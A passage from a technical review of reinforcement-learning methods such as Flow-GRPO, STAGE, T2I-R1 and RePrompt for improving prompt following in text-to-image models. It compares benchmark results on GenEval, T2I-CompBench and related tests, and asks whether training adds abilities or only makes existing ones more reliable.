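A reward that directly checks the constraints produced much larger gains. *STAGE* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained Janus-Pro with GenEval's rules as the reward. Plain GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.86 and the counting score from 0.56 to 0.82. But long training runs made the images worse, and the model gradually lost the ability to draw bicycles with the correct structure.

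Ma and colleagues blame two features of the training. First, pictures for the same prompt often share most of their background. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and one picture has four while another has three, GRPO makes the sky tokens in the first more likely and the almost identical sky tokens in the second less likely. These updates conflict and have nothing to do with the count. STAGE therefore compares the tokens at each position across pictures with opposite advantages. Where the tokens are similar, it shrinks the advantage and strengthens the KL penalty.

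The other is that GenEval's rules often give different pictures the same score, which the researchers think makes entropy fluctuate. STAGE adds a bonus for the pictures with the highest reward in each group,

$$R^{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{1 + (H_{\text{base}} - H_\theta)^2},$$

where $H_{\text{base}}$ and $H_\theta$ are the average entropies of the base model and the current model over the picture's tokens. The bonus is largest when the two are equal. It separates pictures that would otherwise tie, and favours those on which the current model is about as uncertain as the base model.

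With both changes, the GenEval score reached 0.88, only 0.02 above plain GRPO. The difference was larger on T2I-CompBench, whose scoring rules the model had not trained on. Plain GRPO had greatly improved counting on GenEval but left the T2I-CompBench score for numbers unchanged at 0.44, while STAGE raised it to 0.53. STAGE also did better on colour (0.75 against 0.71) and on spatial relations (0.31 against 0.28).

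With a text reader as the reward, plain GRPO raised Janus-Pro's text score from 0.21 to 0.46, and STAGE raised it to 0.49. X-Omni, another model from 2025, goes further and can draw long passages of text. It applies GRPO to an autoregressive network but uses a separate diffusion model for the final rendering. This makes it hard to compare with Janus-Pro, whose decoder only translates tokens into pixels.

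### Writing a plan before the picture

Janus-Pro can answer questions in text and generate images, but it normally does one or the other. *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. For each prompt, the model first writes a short plan describing the picture's objects, their attributes and their arrangement. The program then feeds the prompt, the plan and a start-of-image marker back into the model, which generates the image tokens.

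T2I-R1 trains both planning and image generation with GRPO. The model writes eight plans for a prompt and generates one image from each. An image's advantage applies to all its tokens and all the words of its plan, so a plan that led to a good image becomes more likely even though no program grades the plan itself.

Jiang and colleagues tested four kinds of reward:

- HPS predicts human preference.
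- Grounding DINO, the object detector, checks whether each object is present. If the prompt gives numbers, the reward is the share of object types with exactly the right count. If it gives a position, the layout makes up 60% of the reward and the presence of the objects 40%.
- A question-answering model receives a short question for each object, such as "a red dog?", and the reward is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".
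- ORM judges the match to the whole prompt.

Training with HPS alone worked well for colour but raised the T2I-CompBench score for spatial relations only from 0.21 to 0.24. ORM alone raised it to 0.33. Training on the average of HPS, the detector and the question-answering model raised it to 0.34, but adding ORM to these three lowered it to 0.28, so the final model leaves ORM out. Eight graduate students also ranked pictures by appearance. They preferred those from the model trained with three rewards and nearly always put those from the model trained only on question answering last, although its benchmark scores were about as high.

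Training used 6,786 prompts and took about 16 hours on eight processors. On T2I-CompBench, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.81 for colour, from 0.35 to 0.59 for shape and from 0.49 to 0.72 for texture. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, it rose from 0.35 to 0.54. But on TIIF-Bench, a test of instruction following, the score for text inside pictures fell from 28.8 to 27.6 with short prompts and from 33.8 to 26.2 with long ones.

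The improvement on T2I-CompBench did not extend to GenEval. Ma and colleagues list T2I-R1's GenEval score as 0.79, only 0.01 above Janus-Pro's, and its counting score as 0.53, below Janus-Pro's 0.56. This may be partly because T2I-CompBench gives partial credit. In one published example, a picture with seven vases instead of six scored 50 out of 100 on T2I-CompBench, but it would fail on GenEval.

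*ReasonGen-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with supervised training on 200,000 pictures. OpenAI language models wrote a short caption and a detailed description for each picture, and Janus-Pro learned to produce the description, the marker and the picture in a single sequence. Training then continued with GRPO, using a yes-or-no verdict from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the reward. The GenEval score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, mainly because attribute binding improved from 0.66 to 0.84. Counting rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

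This result depended on every part of the procedure. Without reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.57, far below the original Janus-Pro, so a model that has only learned to write plausible descriptions can follow prompts much worse than one that generates images directly. The score was 0.68 without the supervised stage and 0.45 with a smaller vision-language model as the reward.

Entropy was also hard to control. In a run with no control, it rose sharply after about 100 training steps and the pictures got worse. With a fixed penalty on entropy, it fell, and by about step 80 the model was drawing nearly the same picture every time. Zhang and colleagues solved this by setting a target entropy and letting the training program adjust the strength and direction of the correction. Without this adjustment, the model scored 0.72.

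### Shorter plans

Long plans can introduce mistakes. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Efficiency for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Gu, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of T2I-R1's plan for "six vases". The plan is about 120 words long, despite a 50-word limit in the instruction. It describes only five vases individually, and the picture shows seven. For a circular rug and a triangular coffee table, the plan added an unrequested carpet, and the table came out the wrong shape.

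Their method, ShortCoTI, subtracts a penalty from T2I-R1's reward:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.0005\,(R - 1)\,L.$$

$L$ is the length of the plan and $R$ is the sum of the three image rewards, which ranges from about 1.1 to 2.1. The penalty for a 90-token plan is 0.045 if the picture scores 2.0 but only 0.009 if it scores 1.2. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward short plans on easy prompts and allows longer plans on hard ones.

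The average combined length of prompt and plan fell from 93 to 42 tokens. The GenEval score rose from 0.785 to 0.807, mostly because the position score improved from 0.75 to 0.84. On T2I-CompBench, the overall score rose from 52.6 to 53.4. The score for spatial relations rose from 32.1 to 38.1, but the score for numbers fell slightly, from 62.4 to 60.6.

Much of this improvement is possible without a complex penalty. When Gu and colleagues cut every plan off at 35 tokens during training, the model scored 0.797 on GenEval overall and 0.83 on its position task. They also found that the model did better on some prompts without a plan. Among prompts about shape, plans helped more often with words such as "cylindrical" and "pentagonal" than with "big" or "short".

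### What does the plan add?

T2I-R1's gains could come from better plans or better drawing. The most direct evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained only the plan's words, only the image tokens (with no plan), or both. The top three rows in the table are T2I-CompBench scores, and culture is a category of WISE.

| | Untrained, no plan | Plan trained | Image tokens trained, no plan | Both trained |
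|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shape | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Texture | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Culture | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

For attributes that the prompt states outright, the plan adds almost nothing to the gain from training the model's image tokens. It adds 0.04 for colour and nothing for shape, and the model without a plan scores higher on texture. But for cultural knowledge, training without a plan accounts for only 0.05 of the total gain of 0.26. One such prompt asks for the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is located, and once the plan has named the tulip, the model only has to draw it.

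Training only the plan gave results that look almost as good as training both parts, but this does not isolate the effect of planning. Janus-Pro uses the same transformer for words and image tokens, so training it on the words also changes the weights that generate the image. The untrained model gained very little from writing a plan first. Some of its plans left out objects from the prompt, and others were accurate but did not help it generate the image.

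The table also omits counting and spatial relations, where a plan might seem most useful. Results from Ma and colleagues allow a partial comparison. They trained Janus-Pro using plain GRPO and the same three kinds of reward as T2I-R1, but their model generated images straight from the prompt, without a plan. It scored 0.37 on spatial relations, compared with 0.34 for T2I-R1. It was also slightly ahead on texture, level on shape and behind on colour (0.78 against 0.81). The two groups used different training settings, so small differences mean little, but the plan gave T2I-R1 no visible advantage in placing objects.

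Janus-Pro's GenEval scores after different kinds of training support the same conclusion. The untrained model's scores vary slightly because each group measured them separately.

| Training | Plan? | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.56–0.59 | 0.76–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.78–0.80 |
| T2I-R1 | yes | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| ReasonGen-R1 | yes | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
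| Plain GRPO, GenEval's rules | no | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| STAGE, GenEval's rules | no | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Counting improved a lot only in the two models rewarded by GenEval's own rules, and neither wrote a plan. ReasonGen-R1 has the best score for attribute binding, so its descriptions may help it give each object the right colour, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without them. They did show that the picture depends on the description, because changing "warm sunlight glows softly" to "bright sunlight shines" changed the lighting to match. This doesn't show that the description makes the picture more accurate, and many of the descriptions' most frequent words, such as "soft" and "mood", concern style.

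Plans clearly increase variety. Jiang and colleagues drew ten pictures per prompt and computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many of them are effectively different. Training the image tokens alone lowered the score from 7.0 to 6.3, while training with plans raised it to 8.2, because different plans lead to different pictures. Planning also takes some extra time. Gu and colleagues measured 29.5 seconds per picture without a plan, 34.9 with T2I-R1's plans and 32.0 with the shorter plans.

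### Training only the words

The effect of a prompt's wording is easier to measure when the image generator's weights stay fixed, because any improvement must then come from the wording. *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept FLUX fixed and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reason about a prompt and then rewrite it in 15 to 77 tokens. FLUX generated an image from the rewritten prompt, and the reward combined ImageReward with a rating from GPT-4V. The language model first had supervised training on 8,000 prompts, then GRPO training on another 1,000.

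| FLUX on GenEval | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Rewritten by untrained Qwen2.5-3B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Rewritten by RePrompt | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Rewording the prompts more than tripled the position score. The rewriter can make an unusual scene, such as "a couch below a vase", more plausible, for instance by putting the vase on a shelf above the couch. It also helped generators it had not trained with, raising the position score of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.22 to 0.59 and that of PixArt-Σ, a smaller diffusion model, from 0.10 to 0.40.

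Rewriting prompts is of limited use for counting, because it does not make the image network better at drawing the requested number of objects. Ordinary rewriting lowered the counting score, probably because added detail distracts from the number, and RePrompt's training recovered most of the loss. With Stable Diffusion 3, the score was 0.62 for the original prompts and 0.60 after RePrompt's rewriting. Flow-GRPO, which trains the image network itself, raised the counting score of the closely related Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 0.94 and its position score to 0.96.

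Wu and colleagues also tested RePrompt's two training stages separately. Supervised training alone scored 0.43 on position and 0.44 on attribute binding, while reinforcement learning alone scored 0.41 and 0.53. The large gain in position therefore required both stages, although using both did slightly worse on attribute binding than reinforcement learning alone.

PromptRL trains a prompt-rewriting language model and a flow model together, and reports a GenEval score of 0.97. Flow models trained without a rewriter had already reached 0.95 with Flow-GRPO and 0.98 with DiffusionNFT. GenEval scores this close to the maximum make it hard to detect what the rewriter adds.

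## How large are the gains, and do they carry over to unfamiliar prompts?

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. The table gives the scores that Liu and colleagues report for each type of prompt, along with those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Type of prompt | Medium, before | Medium, after | Large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
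| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Without this training, the larger model is much better than the medium one at counting, but only slightly better on position and slightly worse on attribute binding. The trained medium model equals or beats both untrained models in every row.

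Attribute binding still fails in 14% of the trained model's pictures, compared with 1% for position. But 41% of the training prompts were about position and only 18% about attribute binding, so the difference doesn't show that positions are easier to learn than colours.

In a separate run with a text reader as the reward, the average text score on 1,000 new prompts rose from 0.59 to 0.92. This score uses the edit-distance formula, so 0.92 means roughly one wrong character in twelve, not that 92% of the signs were correct.

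### New combinations of familiar parts

Liu and colleagues kept GenEval's test prompts out of the training set, so the model can't have memorized them. But the training prompts come from the same templates and use the same objects, colours, directions and numbers.

Test prompts are less familiar in some categories than in others. With 80 objects and three numbers, only 240 counting prompts are possible, and GenEval's test set uses 80 of them. A model asked to draw three giraffes has probably practised drawing two or four of them many times. Position prompts allow about 25,000 combinations of two objects and a direction, so the model has to apply "left of" to many pairs it never practised.

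The reward and the final score come from the same detector and nearly the same rules, so the model can raise its score by drawing objects in ways that are easier to detect, as well as by following the prompt better.

### Small differences near the maximum

Some later methods score slightly higher. Tong's group measured 0.97 for a version of TempFlow-GRPO, *PromptRL* (2026) also reports 0.97, and DiffusionNFT reached 0.98. These differences don't reliably show which method follows prompts best.

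GenEval normally uses four pictures for each of its 553 prompts, or 2,212 pictures, so a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 amounts to about 44 more correct pictures. A score of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.005 if each picture passed or failed independently, and about 0.009 if the four pictures for a prompt always passed or failed together. A gap of 0.02 between two models could therefore be real, but gaps of a few thousandths, such as those between the methods Tong's group compared, could easily be due to chance.

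Scores for the same method vary more than that between papers. Flow-GRPO scores 0.95 in its own paper, 0.967 in Tong's comparison and 0.92 in PromptRL's, which also lists DiffusionNFT at only 0.88. Differences in base models or training settings may explain this. The detector's mistakes also matter more near the maximum score, where they account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Unseen objects and larger numbers

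Liu and colleagues tested transfer to new objects by training on 60 of the 80 kinds of object and testing on the other 20. The last column gives the gain from the main experiment, in which training covered all 80.

| Type of prompt | Before | After | Gain, unseen objects | Gain, familiar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
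| Colours | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Attribute binding | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

About four fifths of the overall gain carried over to objects the model had not practised. This is strong evidence against memorization, since a model that had only learned where to put a dog and a bench could not place unfamiliar objects. But the base model could already draw these objects, passing 96% of the time when the prompt asked for just one, so reinforcement learning only had to teach it how to arrange them. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* describes a similar experiment in which abilities the base model largely lacked appeared on practised objects before unseen ones.

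The gains carried over less well to larger numbers of objects. After the model was trained on prompts for two to four objects, its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48, so more than half of those pictures were still wrong.

The improvement has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned something general about how number words relate to layouts, or it may have learned to draw objects that are separate and clearly visible, which would help with any number. Liu and colleagues report only the share of correct pictures, so we can't tell which is right. It would help to know what the model drew when it failed. If it usually drew four objects when the prompt asked for six, it probably learned little about numbers beyond those it practised.

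### A benchmark with other objects and relations

Liu and colleagues took the model from their main experiment and tested it, without further training, on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench. The benchmark's objects and relations differ substantially from those in GenEval's templates.

| Requirement | Before | After | Practised in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | yes |
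| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | no |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | no |
| 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 | yes |
| 3D position | 0.374 | 0.447 | no |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 | yes |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | no |

The score for 2D position (relations such as "left of") nearly doubled. Scores also rose for 3D position (relations such as "behind") and shape, although the model wasn't trained on either. The texture score fell slightly, and the score for non-spatial relations hardly changed. The gains are only roughly comparable because the scales differ between rows, but by far the largest was for 2D position, the most common type of prompt in training.

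Gains on one benchmark do not always carry over to another. In experiments by Ma's group, plain GRPO with GenEval's rules greatly improved Janus-Pro's counting on GenEval but not on T2I-CompBench. A large gain on GenEval may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model handles other counting prompts.

### From human preference to counting

A general reward can also improve specific constraints. In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They removed its last three layers, added a small scoring network, and trained the result on 1.4 million human choices between two pictures for the same prompt. The training used the Bradley–Terry formula and included no object detector or counting rule.

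Because the reward model starts from an image generator, it can also score unfinished, noisy images. The researchers used these scores to train a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At each denoising step, the sampler draws six candidates for the next image, the reward model scores them, and GRPO compares the scores. The table compares the results with Flow-GRPO's.

| GenEval category | Base model | Trained with DRM | Trained with GenEval's rules |
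|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Training FLUX on HPSv2.1 produced only a few more correct counts, and training Qwen-Image on HPSv2 lowered its counting score. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network that can generate good images must model their composition better than one trained to match images with text. This could help a reward model detect extra or merged objects.

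The experiment does not establish that explanation, because another preference model might have improved counting just as much under the same settings. The researchers also trained the generator with PickScore and HPSv3, a later version of HPS, but give no GenEval scores for those runs. They don't specify which prompts they used to train the generator, so it is unclear how unfamiliar GenEval's prompts were.

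Position improved much less, which fits the earlier finding that several preference models are no better than chance at recognizing the correct layout. Yuan and colleagues trained LlamaGen without GenEval's rules and gained only 0.02 overall. They attribute Flow-GRPO's results on position, attribute binding and text to rewards that target the benchmark.

### Other generators and other tasks

Even with GenEval's rules as the reward, the gains vary between generators. In *UniRL-Zero*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that combines a language model with a 1.6-billion-parameter image generator, using 50,000 GenEval-style prompts that did not overlap with the test set. The overall score rose from 0.69 to 0.80, counting from 0.62 to 0.80, and attribute binding from 0.58 to 0.79, but position rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. When the language model first reasoned about the prompt and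 rewrote it, and training covered both the language model and the image generator, position reached 0.50 and the overall score 0.85.

This model started with a higher position score than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so a lack of correct examples to learn from can't easily explain its weak result on position. One possible cause is that its image generator receives the prompt through a set of learned query tokens, which may lose information about how the objects relate to each other. *OmniGen2* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a similar design for compressing instructions into a fixed number of tokens, but neither paper tests whether this affects position. Another possible cause is a shorter or less effective training run.

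OmniGen2, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, generates and edits pictures and places people or objects from reference pictures in new scenes. Wu and colleagues trained it with Flow-GRPO in three stages. The first stage was for editing, with scores from a reward model called EditScore. The second was for text-to-image generation, scored by GenEval's rules, and the third was for using reference pictures, scored by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The researchers also tried several stages alone or in other combinations. GEdit tests editing and OmniContext tests the use of reference pictures, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

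| Reinforcement learning | GenEval | GEdit | OmniContext |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 6.28 | 7.18 |
| GenEval's rules only | 0.94 | 6.30 | 7.24 |
| Text rendering only | 0.78 | 6.13 | 7.33 |
| Editing only | 0.79 | 7.01 | 7.71 |
| Editing, then GenEval's rules | 0.95 | 7.19 | 7.68 |
| Editing, then GenEval's rules, then reference pictures | 0.95 | 7.21 | 7.95 |

Training on GenEval's rules alone barely changed the editing score, although an edit such as adding two cups also involves objects and numbers. Training on text rendering did not improve the GenEval score. But when GenEval training followed editing training, it raised the editing score from 7.01 to 7.19. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that the two tasks reinforce each other. The gain could also be partly due to more training, because the combined run adds 1,500 steps of text-to-image training to 700 steps of editing.

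The group then tested the model on two benchmarks that had not guided the choice of rewards. On OneIG-Bench, a broad test of image generation, the score for matching the prompt rose from 0.787 without reinforcement learning to 0.829 after all three stages. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar prompts, but the gain of 0.04 was much smaller than the 0.17 on GenEval. Running the stages in other orders gave scores of 0.821 and 0.824, so the order made little difference on this benchmark.

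On Emu-Edit, the second benchmark, Wu and colleagues' chosen order beat the base model on every measure. They state that it also beat the alternatives on every measure, but in their own figures a model trained only on GenEval's rules and then on editing preserved the original picture better on both measures of similarity (0.909 against 0.896, and 0.894 against 0.876).

### Evidence from released models

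Developers often add reinforcement learning as the last of several training stages, so a released model's score does not show how much that stage contributed. A few technical reports compare the same model with and without reinforcement learning. In OmniGen2's report, the model's GenEval score rose by 0.17 after this training, which included GenEval's rules.

*SeFi-Image* (2026) reports much smaller effects for a model with five billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its word accuracy on CVTG-2K, which tests several pieces of text in one picture, from 0.878 to 0.895. Its average on LongTextBench, which tests longer passages, rose from 0.967 to 0.978. These scores were already high before reinforcement learning, so there was little room for improvement. The developers describe the compositional scores as "largely stable". They also credit reinforcement learning with better prompt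 following on OneIG-Bench, but the benchmark's score for matching the prompt fell slightly, from 0.870 to 0.865 in English and from 0.811 to 0.806 in Chinese. The overall OneIG score rose because of other parts, such as text and diversity.

In *APT*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, applying the same procedure to four released models. Some of these researchers had also worked on one of the four, Microsoft's Lens. Their method, APT (agentic post-training), uses the DiffusionNFT training algorithm, and GPT-4.1-mini grades each picture against a checklist, as o4-mini does in RubricRL. After every 20 training steps, APT tests the current model on 120 prompts, and GPT-5.4 writes 480 new training prompts that focus on the model's weaknesses.

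None of the test benchmarks supplied training prompts or rewards. The table gives the scores before and after training. GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval, is scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | GenEval | GenEval 2 | CVTG-2K, word accuracy | OneIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 0.70 → 0.86 | 29.1 → 50.7 | 0.48 → 0.80 | 0.521 → 0.523 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.68 → 0.76 | 17.6 → 29.5 | 0.31 → 0.57 | 0.408 → 0.404 |
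| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 → 0.75 | 22.2 → 31.0 | 0.26 → 0.51 | 0.388 → 0.459 |
| LongCat-Image | 0.73 → 0.83 | 28.6 → 34.4 | 0.43 → 0.82 | 0.500 → 0.510 |

All four models improved on the first three benchmarks, so reinforcement learning can improve constraint following without training on the test's own templates. But the gain on GenEval is much smaller this way: 0.08 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a quarter of what Flow-GRPO achieved with GenEval's rules. The two experiments also differ in algorithm, picture size and length of training, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much training on the benchmark's own task adds.

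The Lens team had also written a set of training prompts by hand. Training on those prompts, with the same grader and number of prompts, raised Lens's GenEval score to 0.82 and its GenEval 2 score to 46.4. So most of APT's gain on Lens did not require GPT-5.4 to adapt the prompts to the model's weaknesses.

To test the effect of a narrow focus, Zhang and colleagues then used GenEval's prompts, instead of their own varied set, to find each model's weaknesses. GPT-5.4 still wrote the training prompts. Lens reached its highest GenEval score this way, 0.89, but scored only 41.4 on GenEval 2. It also scored below the untrained model on OneIG-Bench (0.505 against 0.521) and on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts (84.2 against 85.9).

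Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did worse. Its GenEval score rose only from 0.684 to 0.692, while its DPG-Bench score fell from 83.7 to 79.0. When the researchers used OneIG-Bench's more varied prompts to find its weaknesses, its GenEval score reached 0.80. These may be single training runs, and the failure to improve much on GenEval itself suggests that something went wrong in one of them. Even so, both models scored lower on long prompts when short, simple ones guided their training, and GenEval scores alone would not show this.

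### What the best models still get wrong

Models that do well on GenEval can fail on harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) contains 801 prompts, each with at least one requirement that is very difficult to meet. One requires 23 dice whose visible numbers add up to 131, and another a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun.

A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first answers easy questions about the picture, such as whether it contains many dice. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero. For most of the hard questions, the program marks the evidence on the picture, for example with a box around each die or a line along the compass needle. Gemini checks the marks, and the program tries again if they are wrong. Ordinary code then counts the boxes or tests whether the line meets the sun. The strict score is the percentage of pictures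 that satisfy every hard question, and the relaxed score gives partial credit.

Hu and colleagues compared the program's answers with those of 41 people on 365 questions and found 95% agreement. On 117 questions that needed marked evidence, Gemini's answers matched people's 68% of the time without the marks and 91% with them.

The table gives strict scores for some of the systems, including two of the nine categories.

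| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 | 9.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

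Google's Nano Banana Pro was the best image model, with a strict score of 23.9 and a relaxed score of 40.0. The language model GPT-6 Astra did better by writing a web page whose code draws the picture. Code can place exactly 35 objects with a loop, but the pictures look worse. GPT-4.1 rated their appearance 4.6 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.5 for GPT-Image-2.5.

Part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score on prompts that require a calculation rose from 6.5 to 55.8, but the strict score on spatial and 3D reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5. As with RePrompt's results on counting, better wording helps only if the image model can draw what the new prompt describes.

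These scores measure what remains difficult, not the gains from reinforcement learning, because Hu and colleagues did not test any model before and after such training. The image models they compare also differ in size, data and architecture. They chose the prompts because current models find them hard, so a score of 23.9 doesn't mean that Nano Banana Pro fails three quarters of ordinary requests.

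The weakest models may be further behind than the table shows. The program drops a picture from the score if it cannot mark the evidence reliably, and this happened more often with weaker models. Many of the dropped pictures may have been wrong, since objects that overlap or blend into the background are hard to mark and to recognize.

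## Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium failed all of its first 32 attempts at "a cup left of an umbrella". When Zhang and Liu generated 128 pictures with it, four were right. After training with Flow-GRPO, the model got all 32 of its pictures right. Training may have taught it to place objects, or it may already have been able to do so about 3% of the time, and training only made success more frequent. In the second case, a user could get an equally correct picture from the base model by generating many and keeping the best.

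Researchers have debated the same question about language models, where the answer seems to depend on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a model still in pre-training raised both its success rate with a single answer and its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. After supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning mainly raised the probability of answers that were already likely.

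### Success within k tries

The usual test compares the base and trained models at different values of k on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k pictures for a prompt is correct. If training only made success more frequent, the trained model should be ahead at k = 1, but the base model should catch up as k grows.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw $n$ pictures, count the $m$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ pictures would include at least one of them:

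$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose 4 of 32 pictures show the requested four giraffes. There are 10,518,300 ways to choose eight of the 32 pictures, and 3,108,105 of them leave out all four correct ones. So pass@8 is $1 - 0.30$, or about 0.70. The simpler calculation, $1 - (1 - 4/32)^8$, gives 0.66. That formula underestimates pass@8 on average because it treats the measured success rate of 4/32 as exact.

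No number of failures can prove that a model can't draw something. If all 32 pictures fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence), and after 128 straight failures it could still be as high as 2.3%.

### Two patterns in one model

Zhang and Liu ran this test in November 2026 on the 553 GenEval prompts. The base model and the trained model each drew 32 pictures per prompt from the same starting noises. The scores follow the strict rule, which allows no extra objects. The last column gives the number of pictures the base model needs to match the success rate of one picture from the trained model.

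| Type of prompt | Base, 1 picture | Base, 32 pictures | Trained, 1 picture | Trained, 32 pictures | Base pictures per trained picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | over 128 |
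| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
| All 553 prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 |

In the first four rows, one picture from the trained model matches 4 to 10 from the base model, and pass@32 barely changes. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening, a label they use when 32 or fewer base-model pictures match one from the trained model and pass@32 rises by no more than 0.02.

These four categories could hardly have produced a different result, because the base model had already solved 347 of their 353 prompts at least once in 32 tries. Only the other six could reveal a new ability. After training, three of them went from no successes in 32 tries to 31 (for "a carrot and a couch"), 29 and 20. The other three stayed at zero, including the purple bear that the detector classified as a teddy bear. The results therefore show how many tries training saves on easy prompts, but they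 don't rule out that training can teach a model to count, because no GenEval prompt calls for more than four objects.

On position prompts, by contrast, the base model's success rate was 0.89 even with 128 tries, below the 0.94 that the trained model reached with a single picture. Zhang and Liu call this "unlocking", meaning that even 32 pictures from the base model do not match one from the trained model. The base model failed all 32 tries on 31 of the 100 position prompts. The trained model solved all 31, with an average success rate of 93%.

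The base model could often draw the objects in those 31 prompts. Across 128 tries per prompt, it drew each of the two objects exactly once in 28% of its pictures, but it arranged them correctly in only 5% of that group. On the other 69 position prompts, it arranged them correctly in 48% of the pictures that had each object exactly once. After training, that figure rose to 98% on the 31 hard prompts, so the base model's main problem there had been arranging the objects.

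Zhang and Liu give the most weight to comparing each prompt's success rate before and after training. The table groups prompts by how many of the base model's 32 pictures were correct and gives the trained model's average success rate for each group.

| Correct base pictures out of 32 | 0 | 1–2 | 3–8 | 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| All other types | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

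For the other types, prompts that were hard before training tended to remain harder afterwards. On position prompts, the starting point made no difference.

This is good evidence that the improvement on a prompt doesn't come only from the correct pictures the model happened to make for it, but it doesn't prove that the base model lacked the ability. A strong enough push towards correct layouts would bring every position prompt close to the maximum, wherever it started. The base model also solved 20 of the 31 prompts at least once in 128 tries, though only 1.4% of its pictures across all 31 were correct. Training raised this to 93%, which multiplied the odds of success by about 900. For someone who wants the picture, that is hard to distinguish from a new ability. The other 11 prompts had no correct pictures in 128 tries before training and reached 92% after it.

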